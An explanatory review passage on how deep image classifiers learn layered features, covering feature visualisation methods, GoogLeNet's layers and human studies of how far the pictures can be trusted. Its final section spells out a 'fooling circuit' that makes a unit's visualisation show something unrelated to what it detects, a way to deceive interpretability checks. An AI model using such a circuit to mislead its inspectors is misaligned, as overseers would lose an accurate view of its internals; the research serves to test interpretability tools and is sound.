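# Hierarchical feature learning in deep networks: what feature visualisation shows and what theory has yet to explain

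## What does it mean to say that a deep network learns a hierarchy of features?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer does a simple calculation on the results of the layer before it. Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but a training procedure sets the weights, the millions of adjustable numbers that determine what each layer calculates. It does this by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with correct answers.

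Deep networks have dominated image recognition since 2012, and the usual explanation of their success is that their layers learn a hierarchy of features. Early layers detect edges and colours, middle layers detect textures and parts, and late layers detect whole objects. This explanation combines claims about the order of the features, how the network computes them, and how training finds them. Any one of these claims could be false while another is true, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

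### Units, layers and training

The computing element of a network is the unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function F:

output = F(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A common choice for F is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear F, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. A unit's output is called its activation, and the list of all the activations in a layer for a given input is that layer's representation of the input. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in the representation (a particular weighted mix of units), responds to.

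Most of the networks in this field are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and the same set of weights, called a filter, applies at every position. For example, a 3×3 filter with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right gives a large output where the image is dark on the left and bright on the right, and zero where the patch is uniform, so it detects one kind of vertical edge. Sliding the filter over the whole image produces a map of these edges, called a channel. When researchers speak of "a unit" in a convolutional network, they usually mean a whole channel, that is, one filter at all its positions.

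The region of the image that can affect a unit is its receptive field. With filters three pixels wide, a first-layer unit has a receptive field three pixels across, a second-layer unit five, and a third-layer unit seven. A three-pixel receptive field is too small for a unit to respond selectively to a dog, whatever its weights. Many networks also have pooling layers, which typically keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Pooling makes the exact position of a feature matter less, and it also enlarges the receptive fields of later layers (Hadji and Wildes, 2018, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*).

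The standard task is ImageNet classification. The organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people label each one with one of 1,000 object categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The 2012 edition contained 1,431,167 annotated images. Researchers usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring category is correct, or top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct category is among the five highest-scoring.

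LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) illustrate why image classification is hard with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and settings may have very different pixel values, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may have similar ones. A classifier that takes one weighted sum of the pixels cannot group the two Samoyeds together and also separate them from the wolf. It needs a representation that is sensitive to the details that distinguish the animals but unaffected by pose or lighting.

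Training starts from random weights. A loss function expresses the gap between the network's scores and the correct label as a single number. Gradient descent works out how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation makes this practical by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first, so that one backward pass gives the slope of the loss for every weight. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of images, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In end-to-end training, the usual procedure, all the layers change together.

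For the classification task, ImageNet's annotators labelled a photograph "Samoyed" without marking the fur, ears or edges. If a trained network contains detectors for these features, the detectors arose because they helped to lower the loss on the labels.

### From the visual cortex to convolutional networks

The idea of a visual hierarchy predates deep networks. In experiments on cats around 1960, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel distinguished two types of neuron in the primary visual cortex. Simple cells have receptive fields with distinct light and dark regions, and most respond strongly to an edge at one orientation and in one place. According to *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, a sum over those regions predicts how simple cells respond to new stimuli. This makes them similar to the edge filter above. Complex cells also respond most strongly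 to one orientation, but they keep responding when the edge shifts position.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell collects input from several cells whose receptive fields lie along a line, as *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* recounts. These input cells are in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. In their account, complex cells then take input from simple cells, and further types of cell take input from complex ones. The biological version of the hierarchy therefore already combined the claims that later cells prefer more complicated patterns and that they do so because of the input they receive from earlier cells.

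Kunihiko Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980) turned this scheme into a working program. It alternated layers of "S-cells", modelled on simple cells, with layers of "C-cells", modelled on complex ones. A C-cell responded whenever at least one of a group of neighbouring S-cells with the same preferred pattern responded strongly, so a small shift of the pattern made little difference to its response. Training used no labels and changed only the connections into S-cells. For each pattern shown, it picked out the S-cells with the largest outputs, strengthened the connections that had driven them, and made the same change for all their copies at other positions. After many repetitions, each training pattern excited just one C-cell in the last layer, wherever in the image the pattern appeared.

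Fukushima acknowledged that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", since some complex cells receive input directly from the geniculate nucleus, bypassing the simple cells. He still used it to describe the main flow of information.

The neocognitron had the layered architecture of a modern convolutional network, but its training sent no error signal from the output back to the early layers, so nothing adjusted the early features to suit the final task. Hadji and Wildes identify backpropagation, which supplies this signal, as the key addition in LeNet, the 1998 network for reading handwriting on which most later designs build. LeCun and colleagues report that by then a system of this type was reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States. Most computer-vision researchers nevertheless ignored convolutional networks until the 2012 ImageNet competition,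 when one nearly halved the error rate of the best competing methods.

The 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues gives the best-known account of the hierarchy. In this account, the first layer represents edges at particular places and orientations, and the second detects "motifs" (arrangements of edges). The review describes deeper layers more tentatively. A third layer "may assemble" motifs into recognisable parts of objects, such as a wheel or an ear, and later layers "would detect" whole objects from those parts. LeCun and colleagues also claim that many natural signals are themselves "compositional hierarchies", in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts and parts form objects, much as sounds form syllables and syllables form words. Images could have this structure even if networks recognised them in some other way.

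### Order, composition and acquisition

The claim of *order* is that features grow more complex with depth. The most direct way to examine it is with pictures. Researchers can search a collection of photographs for those that excite a unit most, or generate an image that does so, and then compare the results from early and late layers. People judge most of these pictures by eye. The comparison depends on what counts as complex, which has no standard definition. Candidates include the size of the region a feature covers and the amount of variation it tolerates. Even "feature" lacks an agreed formal definition, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's open problems.

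*Composition* is the claim that later features are computed from earlier ones. This is trivially true of a plain layered network, where every unit is a function of the layer before, so the claim has content only if the network computes later features from earlier ones that people can identify. Suppose a late unit responds to dogs' heads. If the claim holds, the unit should have strong positive weights from units for snouts, eyes and fur, in roughly the right spatial arrangement. But it might add up weak contributions from hundreds of units that correspond to nothing in particular, or respond to a patch of fur texture and ignore the arrangement. Even a convincing visualisation of a dog's head can't show which of these the unit is doing.

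To find out, researchers have to read the weights or intervene, for example by switching off the snout unit and measuring whether the response to dogs' heads falls. In *Thread: Circuits*, a series in the online journal Distill, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) called composition the "original narrative of deep learning" and acknowledged that it had met with scepticism. They proposed to test it by examining the roughly 10,000 units of one image network, InceptionV1, and the connections between them. Simon and colleagues still describe compositionality as an assumption that guides interpretability research and that theory has yet to make precise.

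The claim of *acquisition* is that gradient training finds the hierarchical structure from a feasible amount of data and computation. This is separate from order and composition, which describe the finished network and which an engineer could in principle produce by setting the weights by hand.

A general polynomial of degree 8 in 100 variables has about 350 billion coefficients, and a learner that treats them all as unknown needs data on a similar scale. Now suppose that the target consists of three stages of quadratic functions applied in sequence, with 100 intermediate quantities after each of the first two stages. The total degree is still 8, but about a million coefficients are enough to describe the target. A learner that could work out the stages one at a time would break an infeasible problem into three manageable ones. But the training data contain only the final output, not the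 intermediate quantities, and it is far from obvious that reducing the final error in small steps will discover them.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, define hierarchical learning as breaking a complicated target into a sequence of simpler functions, so that learning it takes fewer examples and less time. They observed that deep-learning textbooks credit multi-layer networks with this ability, but that learning theorists knew little about it. Most existing proofs either concerned two-layer networks or treated deep networks as simpler, non-hierarchical methods. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, still call the hierarchical account a "common heuristic explanation" and describe proving it formally as a central goal of the field.

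Evidence about how networks acquire a hierarchy of features comes from controlled experiments and theorems. In the experiments, researchers train networks on artificial data whose hierarchy they built themselves, and measure how many examples the networks need to learn.

### What a guarantee has to specify

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) is the model for such theorems. It proposed studying which concepts a learner can acquire in a reasonable number of steps, meaning one that is polynomial in the size of the problem. With 100 inputs, a number of steps that grows as the square of the input size is 10,000, while one that doubles with each added input exceeds 10³⁰.

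*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the modern definition of the model. The true target function f belongs to a class of possible targets. The learner sees random examples x from some distribution, each with its correct label f(x), and outputs a guess h. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. A guarantee gives the number of examples and the running time needed, as functions of the input size, ε and δ.

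Valiant's framework allows any algorithm that works, but a theorem about deep learning has to fix the architecture and training procedure in advance and show that this procedure succeeds. In exchange, the theorem usually has to hold for fewer input distributions. Valiant required success under every distribution, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li, for instance, prove their result for particular ones, such as Gaussian noise. The target functions must also be restricted, because no efficient learner appears able to learn sufficiently complex ones.

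A complete guarantee therefore specifies the data (both the inputs and the class of targets), the architecture, the training algorithm, the number of examples and the running time. The main theorem of Ren and colleagues specifies all of these. A tree of rewriting rules generates the artificial data, the convolutional network has one layer per level of the tree, gradient descent trains one layer at a time, and the theorem gives explicit bounds on the number of examples and steps. Any of these specifications can differ from practice. For example, Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, assumes that training examples have labels for simple concepts such as "curved line" as well as for complex ones, but ImageNet has only one label per photograph.

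The classical definition also bounds only the errors of the final guess and places no condition on how the learner arrives at its answers, so a network could meet it without any hierarchy inside. To support the acquisition claim, a proof must also establish what the intermediate layers compute. Allen-Zhu and Li's result covers both the network's accuracy and its internal decomposition of the target. Ren and colleagues require somewhat less. Their layers only need to recover stand-ins for the true rules that generated the data, provided these are good enough for the next layer to build on.

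## How are a layer's features made visible, and what do the pictures show?

A first-layer unit is easy to inspect because each of its weights multiplies one pixel value. The weights can be displayed as a small image, which shows the pattern that excites the unit most. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a network almost identical to AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition. The network's first layer contains colour blobs and edge filters at various orientations.

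Weights in deeper layers multiply the activations of other units, so displaying the weights in the same way does not produce a recognisable image. Researchers study these layers with feature visualisation, which is any method that uses images to show what a unit responds to.

### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the operations of a trained network in reverse. They examined a close relative of AlexNet with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below.

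They first feed in a photograph and let the network calculate its activations as usual. Then they choose one activation (one channel at one position) and set all the others in that layer to zero. Three operations carry the chosen value down to the layer below:

1. Unpooling. Suppose that pooling reduced a block with activations 1, 5, 2 and 0 to its maximum, 5. The position of the 5 would normally be lost, so the deconvnet records it in a "switch" on the way up. On the way down, it puts the value back at that position and zeros at the other three.
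2. Rectification. The deconvnet replaces negative values with zero, because the activations it is reconstructing are never negative.
3. Filtering. Each value spreads over the patch that its unit takes input from, in proportion to the unit's weights. With an edge filter that has −1 on the left and +1 on the right, a value of 2 adds −2 to the left of the patch and +2 to the right.

The deconvnet repeats these steps, leaving out unpooling where a layer has no pooling, until it reaches the pixels.

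The picture depends on the photograph as well as the unit, because the switches record where the maxima fell in that photograph. Another photograph could excite the unit just as strongly but set the switches differently, and the deconvnet would place the reconstructed structures elsewhere. The reconstruction therefore looks like a fragment of the original photograph, with the structures that contributed most to the activation standing out. It shows only one activation, so it leaves out any pattern of joint activity across the layer.

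As Zeiler and Fergus point out, the deconvnet procedure is similar to backpropagating a single activation to the pixels. The main difference is at the ReLUs, where backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit was inactive in the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it if the downward signal is negative. Zeiler and Fergus also tried the backpropagation rule and found the pictures much less clear. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) later introduced a variant that works for a broader range of architectures, and used it on a network with no max pooling.

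### From corners to keyboards

For layers 2 to 5, Zeiler and Fergus showed reconstructions of the nine strongest activations of each channel in a random subset, taken over the ImageNet validation images. They placed each reconstruction beside the image patch it came from. For layer 1, they showed the filters themselves.

Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with channels for dogs' faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

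The usual account of the hierarchy predicts this sequence, and the evidence is stronger because the channels were chosen at random rather than hand-picked. But there were exceptions. The nine patches for one layer-5 channel seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background. The usual account would place grass, a texture, in an earlier layer.

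To check the reconstructions, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the strongest layer-5 channel responded. Its activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the reconstruction. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that structure was the dog's face, and hiding it changed the network's prediction to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. So a strong response in a channel doesn't show that the classification depends on that channel.

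Zeiler and Fergus also measured how much variation the layers tolerate, which is one possible meaning of complexity. Small shifts, rotations and changes of scale greatly altered the layer-1 representation but affected layer 7 much less. The final output was stable under shifts and changes of scale, but generally not under rotation.

Another test for features that correspond to parts of a face compared how a layer's activations changed when the same part, such as the left eye, was hidden in five frontal photographs of dogs. If the layer represents left eyes consistently, the changes should be similar in every photograph. On a score where lower means more consistent, layer 5 scored 0.067 and 0.069 for the two eyes and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random regions. At layer 7 the difference between face parts and random regions had almost disappeared, perhaps because the upper layers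 were distinguishing between breeds. The sample is small, but the test measures consistency instead of relying on a visual impression of the pictures.

### When the layers settled, and how useful they were

Zeiler and Fergus also made reconstructions at eight points during training, from epoch 1 to epoch 64 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50.

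The evidence that features form earlier in the lower layers comes from pictures of each channel's strongest activation over the whole training set, and a picture could change abruptly when a different photograph produced the strongest activation. This order would be expected if later features can form only once the earlier ones they draw on are in place. But all the layers were training together, and the same order could appear if complex features take longer to learn.

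To compare the layers numerically, Zeiler and Fergus kept the network up to a given layer, held its weights fixed, and trained a linear classifier on that layer's representation. They trained the classifier to recognise the categories in two other photo collections, using 30 training images per category for Caltech-101 and 60 for Caltech-256.

| Last layer kept | Accuracy on Caltech-101 | Accuracy on Caltech-256 |
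|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Accuracy improved steadily on Caltech-256 but levelled off at layer 5 on Caltech-101, although Zeiler and Fergus describe a steady improvement, with the best results from using all the layers. A weighted sum can separate object categories more easily in later layers, but the accuracy figures don't show whether those layers contain textures, parts or features that nobody has a name for.

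Removing layers and retraining gave a rougher indication of how much depth matters. AlexNet's top-5 error rose from 18.1% to 22.1% without layers 3 and 4, to 22.4% without layers 6 and 7, and to 50.1% without all four. No single layer seemed essential, but the network needed a certain number of them.

The pictures also showed that AlexNet's first layer had few filters for medium-sized detail, and that its second layer contained artefacts caused by moving the first-layer filters four pixels at a time. To fix these problems, Zeiler and Fergus used smaller filters and moved them two pixels at a time, which reduced top-5 error to 16.5%.

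### Generating an image by gradient ascent

A deconvnet needs a photograph to start from. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) had already introduced a method that doesn't, called activation maximisation. It searches for the image x that maximises a(x), the activation of the chosen unit.

For a single unit with two inputs and weights (3, 4), the activation (ignoring the bias and the nonlinearity) is

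a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂

Doubling the input doubles the activation, so there is no maximum unless something limits the size of x. Erhan and colleagues fixed its length, the square root of x₁² + x₂². Among inputs of length 1, (1, 0) gives an activation of 3 and (0, 1) gives 4. The input with the highest activation, (0.6, 0.8), points in the same direction as the weights and gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Activation maximisation therefore returns a scaled copy of the filter for a first-layer unit.

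Gradient ascent finds this input in small steps. The gradient of a(x) lists its slope with respect to each coordinate of x, and here it is always (3, 4). Starting from (1, 0), a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), which raises the activation from 3 to about 4.04. Further steps approach (0.6, 0.8).

For a deep unit, the gradient changes as the image changes, and no simple formula gives the best input. Backpropagation can still compute the gradient at each step. The calculation is the same as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

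x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size. The procedure usually starts from random noise. It may stop at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve even though a very different image would activate the unit more strongly.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on networks with three hidden layers, trained without labels on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. On the natural images, second-layer units responded to gratings and corners, and third-layer units to more complicated patterns. On the digits, some third-layer units produced shapes resembling digits. To the researchers' surprise, nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern for a given unit. With patches 20 pixels wide, the optimisation no longer converged to a single pattern, and they doubted that a deep unit would have one simple preferred input in larger images.

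Most later work replaces the fixed length with a penalty, and maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

The regulariser R(x) is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, and λ sets its weight. In the two-input example, R(x) = x₁² + x₂² with λ = 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8) again.

Instead of one activation, researchers can maximise the activation of a whole channel or the network's score for a class such as "dumbbell". Google Research's *Inceptionism*, the 2015 post on the technique known as DeepDream, starts from an ordinary photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen layer already responds to. Lower layers tend to add strokes and simple ornaments to the photograph.

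### Why deep units give noise

Without a regulariser, gradient ascent on a deep unit in an image classifier usually produces an image that looks like television static. The unit responds very strongly to it, but people can't recognise anything in it.

One reason is the number of pixels. An input to AlexNet has 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values each, or about 155,000 numbers. Over small distances the network behaves almost linearly, so the effects of many tiny changes add up. If a slight change to each number raises the activation by 0.001 on average, the total gain is about 155. The changes needn't form any shape. Training used only photographs, so it did nothing to prevent strong responses to images that no camera would produce.

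This doesn't explain why the noise is mainly high-frequency, with brightness that changes rapidly from one pixel to the next. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the first layer is the cause. Its five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five with the highest. To use both low- and high-frequency filters, second-layer units may need larger weights on the high-frequency ones, which would then amplify high frequencies in the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, point instead to pooling and to filters that skip positions, both of which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands the effect.

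### What regularisers change

Frequency penalties act on the noise directly. One of them, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1. Blurring the image between steps has a similar effect. But real edges are also rapid changes in brightness, so these methods weaken them along with the noise.

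Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. A pattern that works only at one exact alignment with the network's filters loses its effect after a shift, whereas a shape such as an ear remains recognisable. Olah and colleagues combined shifts of up to 16 pixels with rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5%. They also treated the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and adjusted the strength of each wave instead of the value of each pixel. This changes the direction of steepest ascent and leads to smoother images. They couldn't tell whether this change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different results.

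Even with these methods, an image for the class "bell pepper" tends to contain scattered pieces of pepper rather than one whole pepper. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives two possible explanations. The network may have learned only local clues, such as shiny green skin, or pixel-by-pixel optimisation may be bad at coordinating distant parts of an image.

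Learned image priors deal with the optimisation problem by restricting the search to realistic images. In the method Nguyen and colleagues describe, a separate generator network G turns a list of 4,096 numbers, h, into an image. Gradient ascent then adjusts h to maximise a(G(h)) − λR(h), so one step can change a whole object. The resulting images are far more realistic, but if one shows a complete pepper, the pepper's shape may come from the generator rather than the network under study.

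A single optimised image shows only one of the things that excite a unit. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of a "grocery store" unit, which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shopfront. To show more of this range, Olah and colleagues optimise several images together and add a diversity term that penalises similarity between them. They measure similarity by recording how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same positions in an image, then comparing these records across images.

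Their example of unit 143 in the layer mixed4a shows how much the diversity term can matter. The ordinary optimised image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one curved upwards, so fur seemed a better description. Photographs that excited the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. However, the diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, because it pushes the images to differ.

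### The layers of GoogLeNet

The best-known pictures of the hierarchy come from *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues. It visualises GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier whose main layers are named mixed3a to mixed5b. The table uses the article's labels for summarising the sequence, and most of the examples come from its appendix.

| Layer | Label | Examples |
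|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edges | Edge filters at various orientations |
| mixed3a | Textures | Simple textures within a small receptive field |
| mixed4a | Patterns | Bookshelves, text, dogs' eyes |
| mixed4b, mixed4c | Parts | Billiard balls, trees, wheels, houses |
| mixed4d, mixed4e | Objects | Dog snouts, snake heads, turtle shells, sombreros |
| mixed5a | None | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
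| mixed5b | None | Mostly "nonsensical collages" |

The early layers show a clear progression. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes conv2d0 units as Gabor filters, a standard mathematical model of an edge detector. Some units in the next layer respond to similar patterns but tolerate changes of position, as complex cells do in the visual cortex. Textures become more elaborate from mixed3a to mixed3b but remain local. The appendix reports a large increase in complexity at mixed4a, just after a pooling step that enlarges the receptive fields.

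The labels fit the later layers less well. Houses appear in a layer labelled "parts", and snouts appear in one labelled "objects". Texture detectors persist as far as mixed4e, where they respond to surfaces such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower. From mixed4a onwards, the units are mixed, and "parts" and "objects" describe a tendency among them.

Many units in these layers are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 in mixed4e responds to cat and fox faces and also to car bodies. By mixed5b, individual units no longer seemed to match meaningful ideas. The pictures therefore grow more complex through most of the network, then become harder to interpret near the end. Olah and colleagues concluded that single units may be the wrong thing to visualise, and that directions in a layer's activations deserve study too.

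### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Several older methods are still used. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses plain gradient ascent, as Erhan and colleagues did. *NeuronEye* (2026) shows the image patches that activate a feature most strongly and masks everything else. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied gradient ascent to a model that predicts human brain activity. Their images grew in scale and complexity from the primary visual cortex to V4, an area further along the visual pathway.

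Many researchers now visualise directions found by a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. This additional network re-expresses a layer's activations using a large set of directions, only a few of which are active for any one image. The directions tend to be less polysemantic than units, meaning that each responds to fewer unrelated things. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, found that their method needed a sparse autoencoder for transformers, a newer architecture, but not for convolutional networks.

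The regularisers have also changed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) argues that reliance on tricks kept feature visualisation from spreading to larger networks, and presents a simpler method, MACO. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at values typical of photographs and optimises only the positions. Yamauchi and colleagues use it to generate their images.

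*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with distribution matching. It collects photographs that excite the unit, then generates an image whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution. To visualise a class, it uses photographs of that class. Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to identify the class shown in images generated from ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier. CLIP was correct for 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's and 7% of those made with the 2017 method, compared with 69% of real photographs. VITAL's images are easier to recognise partly because the method imitates real examples of the class.

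Diffusion models, image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step, now serve as learned priors. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) push each step of the generator towards images that excite the chosen feature. They tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision model. The four human raters, who didn't know which method had produced which images, scored how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural-looking images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

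### What the pictures measure and what the viewer decides

An optimised image is a local maximum of a(x) − λR(x), so it depends on both the unit's activation a and the regulariser R. Zhou and colleagues make this precise by treating the regulariser as an assumption about which images are likely. Penalising total variation, for instance, means assuming that images are smooth, so the result will look smooth whatever the unit responds to.

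An image optimised to produce the maximum response is also an extreme case. The images that Bladon and Bent optimised for the brain's face area produced about four times the predicted response of a photograph of a face, and they call such images "super-stimuli" rather than typical examples. The few dataset photographs that produce the strongest responses are realistic, but they can mislead too. Yosinski and colleagues found a unit that responded to flowers, although its top nine images contained dogs' faces and no flowers. Another unit's top nine images were all human faces, but the unit also responded to the faces of cats and lions.

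Researchers make other choices by eye. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of regulariser settings and kept four that gave recognisable images in complementary styles. They picked the images for their main figure by hand to show diversity and interpretability, though they also published an image for every channel in the convolutional layers. Choosing settings for recognisability makes the pictures more useful, but it also makes recognisable pictures weak evidence that the network's features match human concepts.

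The viewer then has to name what the picture shows and decide whether it is more complex than a picture from another layer. Erhan and colleagues noted in 2009 that it was "up to us to decide" which examples fit an optimised pattern. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside a diffusion model, still relies on qualitative judgement because the field has no accepted measure of human interpretability. User studies like the one by Zhou and colleagues measure how much people agree about a picture, but checking whether the picture describes the unit correctly requires separate tests.

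It is also easy to mistake the order in which features appear across layers for evidence that the network builds later features from earlier ones. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the announcement of the GoogLeNet work, describes the network as using edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts. The pictures alone can't establish this, since they leave out the weights between units.

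## How far can the pictures be trusted?

A picture of what excites a unit is useful if it helps people predict how the unit will respond to images they haven't seen. Researchers have tested this by showing people the pictures and asking them to predict the unit's responses. They have also checked how networks process the pictures, and worked out what anyone could in principle infer about a unit from the input that excites it most.

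### Predicting a unit's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network. They tested channels of InceptionV1, using the 2017 visualisation method of Olah and colleagues. Each participant saw nine optimised images that gave a channel a very high activation and nine that gave it a very low one, along with two photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's range. The participant had to pick the photograph that activated the channel more strongly, so guessing would succeed half the time.

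Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time, which shows that the optimised images carry information about the unit. When real photographs with extreme activations replaced these images, accuracy rose to 92%, and correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, with 72% accuracy for the optimised images and 91% for the photographs.

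Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the researchers chose channels at random or picked ones with especially clear pictures. The second result weakens the suspicion that published visualisations look informative only because someone selected the best ones.

Optimised images could still have an advantage that this task doesn't measure. Olah and colleagues had argued that optimisation isolates what causes a unit to respond. Photographs may not do this. Dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit needs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering parts of photographs. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made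 two copies, each with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

Participants guided by optimised images were right about 67% of the time. Photographs, or a mixture of the two, gave almost exactly the same accuracy. Participants with no guide still reached 60%, and a rule that ignores the channel and picks the copy with the main object less covered would score 63%. Lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores, because the two researchers who designed the task did only slightly better than the crowdsourced participants. The squares had a fixed size and shape and may have been too coarse to separate an eye from a face, but the experiment still didn't show the causal advantage expected of optimised images.

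Both experiments used InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest architectures looked slightly worse, even though larger networks might have had room to give each feature its own unit. Photographs helped more than optimised images for every network. The optimised images may have been at some disadvantage because researchers had developed the method mainly on InceptionV1, though the 2023 study adjusted the method's most important settings for each network.

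The study also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs in ImageNet with ones that activated a unit more strongly than about 99% of the others. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to 50%, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. Participants had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme responses but could predict little about the rest of its behaviour.

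### Changing the pictures without changing the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) deliberately altered networks to show that a unit's picture can have nothing to do with how the unit responds to photographs.

Their "fooling circuit" relies on the fact that a small classifier can easily distinguish photographs from optimised images, including the half-finished images that appear during optimisation. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The detector E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image. Geirhos and colleagues then add three units, where k is a large constant:

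B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Suppose k = 100, D = 3 and F = 5. For a photograph, E = 1, so B = max(0, −97) = 0, C = 5 and A = 5, the same as the feather unit F. During optimisation, E = 0, so B = 3, C = max(0, −95) = 0 and A = 3, the same as the doughnut unit D. Unit A therefore acts as a feather detector on every photograph, but gradient ascent on A produces a picture of a doughnut.

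Geirhos and colleagues built this circuit into InceptionV1 for every unit in the last layer, so that each one produced another class's picture. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. The drop came from the detector, which was correct 99.49% of the time. A slightly modified circuit could make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa.

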